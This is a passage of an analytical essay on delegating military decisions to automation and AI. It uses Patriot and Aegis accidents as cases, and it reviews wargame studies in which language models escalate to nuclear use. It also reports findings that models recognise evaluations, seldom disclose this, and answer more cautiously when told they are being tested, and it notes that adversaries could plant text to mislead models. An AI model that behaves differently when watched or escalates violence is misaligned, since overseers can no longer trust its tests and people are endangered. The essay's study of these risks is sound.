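Several causes of the Patriot shootdowns are present again, including the use of a machine outside the conditions it was built for. Companies built language models for general use, and the Pentagon put one into Maven, which proposes targets. The model may do that job well, but its success at office work doesn't prove that it will, just as Safeguard's design didn't prove that Patriot was safe.

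Training is an even closer match. Hawley writes that by 2017, American air defence had worked for roughly 20 years under a legal requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Officials and developers were confident they met it, even when control meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Directive 3000.09 leaves a similar gap by asking for "appropriate" human judgement. Hawley says he no longer knows what adequate training would be for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system, and thinks it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision at all.

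Fear of a rival is another similarity between the historical cases and AI. It helped push the US Army to adopt the Pentomic division before anyone had shown that the division could fight. China's plans for AI in war create the same pressure, and so does Trump's June order to supply the newest models "without delay".

The evidence about AI in war is better than the evidence about nuclear war was in the 1950s. Ukraine, Russia, Israel and the United States have all used AI in combat, while no army had fought a nuclear war. But most of what outsiders know comes from manufacturers, officials and anonymous officers. A force also learns from combat only if it examines its mistakes, so the long delay in reviewing the Minab strike is a bad sign.

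### How AI differs from earlier automation

Patriot's computer did one job by fixed rules, so testers could at least list the kinds of object it would meet. A language model will attempt almost any question an officer types. Testers can't list all of those in advance, so the model is more likely to behave in ways they did not expect.

Generality may also reduce some of the brittleness that Hawley described. A general model can weigh flight schedules and radio messages, which Patriot's rules had no way to use. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks this might have helped him in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy, so he let his men fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he still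 opposes letting a machine make the decision.

AI is harder to inspect than the systems in the historical cases. Investigators could trace the Dhahran failure to a rounding error of a ten-millionth of a second, and programmers could correct it. Training sets the behaviour of a modern AI model through billions of numbers, and engineers cannot read rules from them in the same way. A partial substitute is to have another AI review the model's actions and the reasoning it writes down. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that several of the properties that make this review possible are weakening. Readable rules do not guarantee that errors will be corrected either, since the criteria used to misclassify the Tornado were written down and nobody narrowed them.

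An enemy can also deceive AI in new ways. Armed forces have long tried to fool sensors, and in 1991 metal strips released by a friendly ship fooled a Phalanx gun. But researchers have known since 2013 that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program mislabel it. An enemy could write text to mislead a language model that reads intercepted messages. Such a trick could work against every copy of the same model, while a trick that fools one lookout may not fool another.

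AI models also change faster than a force can write instructions for them. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in January that the length of task models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. At that pace, the length would grow about seventeenfold in a year. The US Pacific Fleet took about a year after the Battle of the Coral Sea to issue common rules for its carriers, and the carriers changed far less in that time.

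METR's tasks mostly involve software, and its estimate measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. That success rate is far too low for a weapon, so the estimate cannot show how quickly AI is becoming fit for combat. It does suggest that by the time a force has a manual or test result for a model, it may already have replaced that model. A force could keep an older version until its crews understood it, but it would then be choosing to accept some lag.

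### Models that can tell they are being tested

Some AI models can distinguish tests from real use, which Patriot's software could not do. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites British government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent, so testers will often not know that it has recognised a test.

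An experiment on decisions to start a war shows why this could matter. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to attack another country from 0 to 100. The models received high or low forecasts for success, public support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, and each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

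The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect on the other three. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models, mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Chupilkin found no clear general rise in the weight given to civilian victims.

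The sentence mentions human values, so it may simply have worked as a hint, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of being tested. The experiment also did not examine models that infer for themselves that they are in a test. Even so, a force that tried out an AI adviser under a heading such as "safety evaluation" could get more cautious answers than its commanders would get in a war.

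### Language models in command of simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries in a crisis. The crisis lasted 14 simulated days, and the models chose among 27 preset actions, from negotiation to starting a conflict, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but most of the models occasionally made violent or nuclear moves.

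The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Both experiments used models far weaker than today's.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more elaborate game, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

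In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding something, even when it was losing. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, though in two of those cases a random accident built into the game pushed the model's choice up to that level. The models also behaved differently when the scenario set a deadline:

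| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and its opponents took advantage. When it faced defeat by a fixed date, it escalated sharply. Tests without deadlines would have made it look cautious. The sample is small, and the deadline games used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

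Payne's rules probably encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. Payne also seems to have overcounted nuclear use. He counted any action above a certain point on the scale as nuclear use, but the scale ranked threats of strategic attack above actual nuclear use on the battlefield, so a model that only made such a threat would be counted.

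A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use than Payne's games did. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, placed different countries in them and put every question to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent. These models answered single questions and had no opponent, which probably explains much of the difference.

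The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying for a commander, who could not tell from asking once whether an answer was the model's usual one. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Small changes in wording can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without risk of retaliation. The prompt told the models to win and did not mention civilians. In one version, the country was already winning, so the strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, adding an instruction to reason in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. With an instruction to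 reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

Models can also seem quite peaceful. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of American graduate students had used in four crisis exercises. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability. They matched the students' choices in 25 to 54 per cent of first-round decisions and 16 to 33 per cent of second-round ones. Each menu had three to six options, so guessing would have matched 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about the same as the models' second-round rate. The students also escalated between rounds, so escalation in a game is not unique to machines.

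### What the games cannot show

Payne acknowledges that nobody is proposing to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, and according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. The games are more relevant to the advice that reaches leaders, but none of them included a leader who read the advice and could reject it. They also tested bare models rather than the system an army would use, whose instructions, documents and software could make it behave better or worse.

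The menus also limited the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 40 of 136 answers. On arms control, every model that chose it proposed conditional cooperation. The experiment had no human answers for comparison either, so it cannot show whether the models are more warlike than the officials they might advise.

Above all, these tests use strategic questions written in text, while armed forces mostly use AI to find vehicles in images, rank targets and steer drones. How often a model makes nuclear threats doesn't show how often it would mistake a school for a barracks. The tests support a narrower finding, that a model can give different advice on the same facts when someone asks twice, changes the language or sets a deadline. A force that has tested one version of a question therefore knows little about how the model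 will answer the others. This supports the comparison with Patriot, whose crews trusted a record that did not cover the conditions they met.

### Does speed force delegation?

The usual argument for letting AI decide rather than only advise is that war is becoming too fast for people, and that forces relying on human decisions will always react too late against an enemy that lets machines decide. The argument is strongest for missile defence. A crew facing a Scud may have only seconds, and Hawley accepts that the detailed steps of such an engagement are too complex and fast for a person to take part in directly.

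It is much weaker for choosing targets to attack, because the attacker usually sets the pace. Removing the person also saves little time there. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary strike takes a little over nine hours and that AI does the first two steps ten times faster:

| Step | Without AI (minutes) | With AI (minutes) | With AI and no approval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and identify the target | 360 | 36 | 36 |
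| Choose the target and weapon | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Authorise the attack | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Get the weapon to the target | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 550 | 172 | 162 |

Here AI saves 378 minutes while a person still approves the strike, and removing that person saves only ten more. If hundreds of strikes are waiting for approval, a force can assign more officers to review them at the same time. Speed is therefore a much stronger reason to use software like Maven than to take people out of the decision, provided that the reviewers get enough time to check.

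Some attacks fall in between. A mobile missile launcher may be visible for only a few minutes, and a drone may lose its radio link just before impact. The drone's pilot has already chosen the target, so letting the machine finish the attack hands over much less than letting it search for its own target.

Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in ground combat, where a figure in a window could be hanging up laundry or preparing to shoot. He is right about ground combat, but the sky over Iraq in 2003 was not simple either. A better test is whether nearly everything that looks like a target is one, and whether the enemy determines how much time there is to decide. A salvo of ballistic missiles meets both conditions, but a list of buildings drawn up weeks before a war meets neither.

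Advocates can reply that better AI will make the second look unnecessary. Hawley describes today's systems as stuck in a "dangerous middle ground", a phrase from the design writer Donald Norman. They are automated enough that people lose touch with the work, but not reliable enough to run unsupervised. In 2017 he expected air defence to stay there for the foreseeable future. AI has improved a great deal since then, so he may have been too pessimistic about some tasks, but a force would need evidence from each task to know.

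Speed can also be dangerous. In 86 per cent of matches in Payne's games, an accident made a model's move more forceful than the one it had chosen. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the attack. After nuclear-level moves of any kind, opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The rules rewarded escalation, so this figure is a poor guide to a real crisis. But if two forces let machines respond to attacks immediately, leaders would have no time to explain that the first shot was a mistake.

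## How can armed forces avoid both errors?

Armed forces can do better than automating everything or nothing if they decide about one function at a time, such as intercepting ballistic missiles or identifying aircraft, and gather the evidence that each decision needs. Without any automation, a force would be too slow to stop missiles, but automating everything would repeat the Patriot shootdowns.

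### When does delegation pay?

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out a method for choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the average cost of each one's mistakes. For air defence, the comparison needs these quantities:

- *r* is the share of contacts (objects that the radar detects) that are hostile.
- *M* is the cost of missing a hostile contact.
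- *F* is the cost of firing at a friendly one.
- *q* is the miss rate, the share of hostile contacts that get through.
- *p* is the wrong-shot rate, the share of friendly contacts that the defender attacks.

The person and the machine each have their own *q* and *p*. The average cost per contact is *r* × *M* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *F* × *p*. Delegation pays when this cost is lower for the machine, which happens when:

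*r* × *M* × (human *q* − machine *q*) > (1 − *r*) × *F* × (machine *p* − human *p*)

The left side is the gain from missing fewer enemies, and the right side is the loss from more wrong shots. If the left side is larger, a force that still makes a person approve every shot is making the error of doctrinal lag.

Here is an example with invented figures. The machine misses 5 per cent of missiles. A person who checks each alarm misses 20 per cent, because checking takes time. The machine attacks one friendly aircraft in 10,000 and the person one in 100,000. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so *M* and *F* are both 1.

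| | Missile salvo | Sky full of friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 12 | 12 |
| Friendly aircraft | 40 | 40,000 |
| *r* | 0.23 | 0.0003 |
| Left side (gain) | 0.035 | 0.000045 |
| Right side (loss) | 0.00007 | 0.00009 |
| Better choice | Machine | Person |

In both cases the machine stops 1.8 more missiles than the person. It also shoots down 0.0036 more friendly aircraft in the salvo and 3.6 more in the crowded sky. Each is equally accurate in both cases, but the machine is the better choice in the salvo and the person is the better choice in the crowded sky.

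The machine becomes the better choice in the crowded sky too if a missed missile does more than twice as much harm as a wrong shot. That is quite possible, since one Scud killed 28 people at Dhahran and the Tornado had a crew of two. The rule can therefore support automatic defence against ballistic missiles even in busy airspace. It gives much less support to automatic fire at aircraft, because a crew with several minutes to decide may miss no more of them than the machine does. The left side of the rule is then zero, and delegation is justified only if the machine fires fewer wrong shots.

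Rates measured in the wrong conditions can also reverse the answer. Suppose a test range had few aircraft that resembled missiles, and the machine's wrong-shot rate there was one in 50,000. Using that rate for the crowded sky would lower the right side to 0.00001, and the force would hand the decision to the machine when it should not. But a person who checks carefully in a quiet drill may miss far more in a real salvo, so the drill would make the case for automation look too weak.

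Such rare errors are hard to measure. If a machine watches *n* friendly aircraft and attacks none, a force can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 aircraft without a mistake, while 300 passes at a test range without a mistake show only that it is below one in 100. A force could collect this evidence by leaving the machine on with its launchers disabled and recording what it would have attacked. The 2003 campaign, with 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, would have supplied enough flights quickly, although repeated flights along the same route add less evidence than varied ones.

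Averages also hide how errors cluster. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas identical machines probably share the same flaw. *F* should therefore include every wrong shot the machines could fire before somebody stops them. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator already suspects is there. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has more chances to find the wrong target, but it can hit only one. A reusable drone with the same faulty software could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

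### Tests and exercises that can go wrong

Tests give accurate rates only if the crew can fail them. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a GAO report that criticised the Aegis tests held before the Vincennes shot down an airliner. Threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the range signalled that a test was about to start, so crews could predict the direction, timing and type of attack. GAO published the report three weeks after the shootdown, but it had finished its interviews in March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight had little influence on them.

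Patriot's tests had a different gap. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, said the system needed testing against realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. In another report, DOT&E said a shortage of simulators had limited testing to one battery at a time. A test with one battery could not have revealed the false missile track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, because, as Ding explains, tracks of that kind appear when several Patriot radars close together follow the same aircraft.

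Unscripted tests find more faults. Patriot crews, for example, repeated the errors of 2003 whenever testers surprised them. But even unscripted tests cannot find every fault. When eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. No test had exposed the fault, even though everyone knew about the date line.

Large exercises can guard against both errors if senior officers are allowed to lose them. The best example is the US fleet exercises between the world wars, because the 1929 exercise showed both what carriers could do and that battleships could catch them. Such exercises seem to help most when somebody has to act on the results, but as Jones notes, even in 1942 the Navy had no organisation whose job was to collect the lessons of combat and spread them through the fleet. The evidence for these exercises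 comes from a few well-known cases, and nobody has compared forces that hold them with forces that do not.

### Granting authority in steps

Whether a machine should have authority depends on the function, so a force should grant it for a particular mission and place. C-RAM, an American gun system that protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, works roughly this way. The Army designed it after the Patriot shootdowns. Its computer tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire into the sky around them. The computer also aims the gun, but a person first confirms that the target is a rocket or a mortar bomb and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The computer handles the tasks it does more precisely than a person, and the person watches for situations that its designers did not foresee.

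Scharre compares the human operator to a circuit breaker in a stock market, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. People stopped Patriot after its first mistakes in 2003. He argues that a version nobody could stop might have shot down many more aircraft, because the conditions behind the Tornado shootdown would have recurred. Nobody can test that, but Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

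Withdrawing authority after an error needs the same precision. The Air Force banned Patriot units from firing without permission, even at ballistic missiles. That made sense until investigators understood the false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown, but similar limits still applied in 2017. A force could set the standard for restoring authority in advance, such as how many contacts the system must classify correctly with its launchers disabled.

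Withdrawing authority matters more with AI, because engineers usually can't trace a model's error to its cause and so can't be sure that a correction has removed it. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so authority should lapse until that version has its own record. Building these records takes a lot of work if every version needs 30,000 clean contacts.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

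The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that testing and training can reduce accidents in some systems but never eliminate them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure causes the next before people can intervene.

His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. The emergency supply failed too because somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Another valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and its light also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

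Perrow also thought such systems were hard to command. Failures spread quickly, so somebody at the centre must have control, but only the people on the spot understand the details well enough to respond. He concluded that societies must accept the accidents, redesign the systems or close them.

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which seemed likely to have disasters but rarely did. The group called them high-reliability organisations. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* summarises the traits that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described such organisations as sharing. Their members worry about small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most make the decision, whatever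 their rank.

The last habit answers Perrow's problem of command. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) observed in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that even the lowest-ranked sailor on a carrier's flight deck must halt flight operations if something looks dangerous, without asking a superior. A sailor who turns out to be wrong faces no penalty.

The two theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow's claim has no time limit, so a long safe record cannot refute it. Roberts, who helped found the rival field, concedes that its researchers mostly picked organisations they already thought were reliable, studied only parts of them (such as flight operations on a carrier), and never agreed on a definition.

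The false track behind Patriot's shootdown of the F/A-18 is close to what Perrow describes. The Tornado shootdown is not, because the Army's own tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Perrow's argument is therefore a poor excuse for known faults, but it supports leaving time between shots so that an unforeseen fault does less damage.

### Patriot units, carriers and submarines

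Hawley, who has read Perrow as well as Weick and Sutcliffe, calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents. But he also wrote in 2017 that Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organisations, which he attributes partly to soldiers leaving their crews before they become expert.

Carriers complicate that explanation, because almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so and many officers arrive new to their jobs. Rochlin and colleagues think the ships stay safe because they never stop training, so nearly everyone is both a teacher and a student. Long-serving petty officers also carry knowledge from ship to ship. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training before deployment to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise. The Navy later cut joint training for the Gettysburg's strike group as well.

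High turnover is probably more dangerous in a Patriot unit than on a carrier because Patriot crews get less real practice. A carrier launches and lands aircraft constantly, so everyone sees a mistake at once. A Patriot crew may serve for years without firing in combat, and its wrong habits can go unnoticed. Patriot crews need longer service, or much more realistic simulation, to reach the same standard. The Army's successful trial of harder training supports this, but it was a single trial.

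Good habits on deck also do not spread automatically to the rest of a navy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Patriot with Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently, depending on doctrine, training and certification. The Navy still shot down an airliner and one of its own jets with Aegis. Letting experts bypass procedures can backfire too. Before the destroyer John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, its captain had become used to running the steering system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards.

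Reports of near misses help only if somebody must respond to them. Pilots knew before 2003 that Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft, and the military knew that Mode 4 IFF was unreliable, but no office seems to have had the power to insist on repairs.

After the American submarine Thresher sank with everyone aboard on a test dive in April 1963, the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies materials, construction, maintenance and testing. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan testified in 2003 that his engineering office was the authority for the programme's technical requirements. According to the Navy's shipbuilding command, NAVSEA, the United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963, or about one every three years. It has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have a SUBSAFE certificate.

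This is some of the best evidence for independent certification, though submarines also improved in other ways after 1963. But it covers a narrow physical danger. In 2001 the submarine Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship, the Ehime Maru, and killed nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, reports that two crewmen did not question their captain although their jobs required it, and describes a reliable crew becoming unreliable within hours.

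### Review before design choices harden

A review of a finished weapon, such as the one Directive 3000.09 requires before fielding, can come too late to change much. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents, which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made in the earliest stage of design. He argues that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers overlook this stage because they start with equipment already in use.

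His best example is Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis. Jaffe had served on ships with similar equipment in Vietnam and wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left this out, and the crew of the Vincennes later mistook a climbing aircraft for a descending one. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. He gave this account long after the event, but the omission is not in dispute.

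Involving users early seems to help. Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit, built the program that scheduled flights for the 2021 evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the team worked with its users to repair it within 12 hours. This was one operation with a planning tool, so it proves little about weapons. Constant updates also conflict with the need for a long test record, so a force would have to decide which parts of a weapon may change without new tests.

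### Costs and objections

All these safeguards delay a weapon. In the invented salvo, each attack during testing lets 1.8 more missiles through than necessary. In wartime, a force may be right to use an unproven machine against a salvo while it continues testing the machine in busier airspace.

They are also expensive. Scharre gives figures from 2004 suggesting that even rigorous testing left 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of software. At those rates, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. NASA left almost no errors in the space shuttle's 500,000 lines, but this took a great deal of labour. A force can probably afford that level of care only for the small part of a system that decides what to attack.

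The strongest objection is that rivals may skip these steps. A rival's faster weapons leave people less time to respond, which raises the human miss rate. That is a good reason to delegate the functions those weapons affect, such as defence against a drone swarm, but no others. A rival that hurries may shoot down its own aircraft, but it could also gain an advantage if its machines happen to work, and no historical case shows how large that advantage would be.

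Human approval can also become a formality. A person who approves everything prevents no wrong shots but still takes time, so the force intercepts fewer missiles. By the delegation rule, it would do better to let the machine fire without approval. A force that wants a real check has to measure how well it works, for example by adding known errors to the list of proposed targets, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before anyone acts on them. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.
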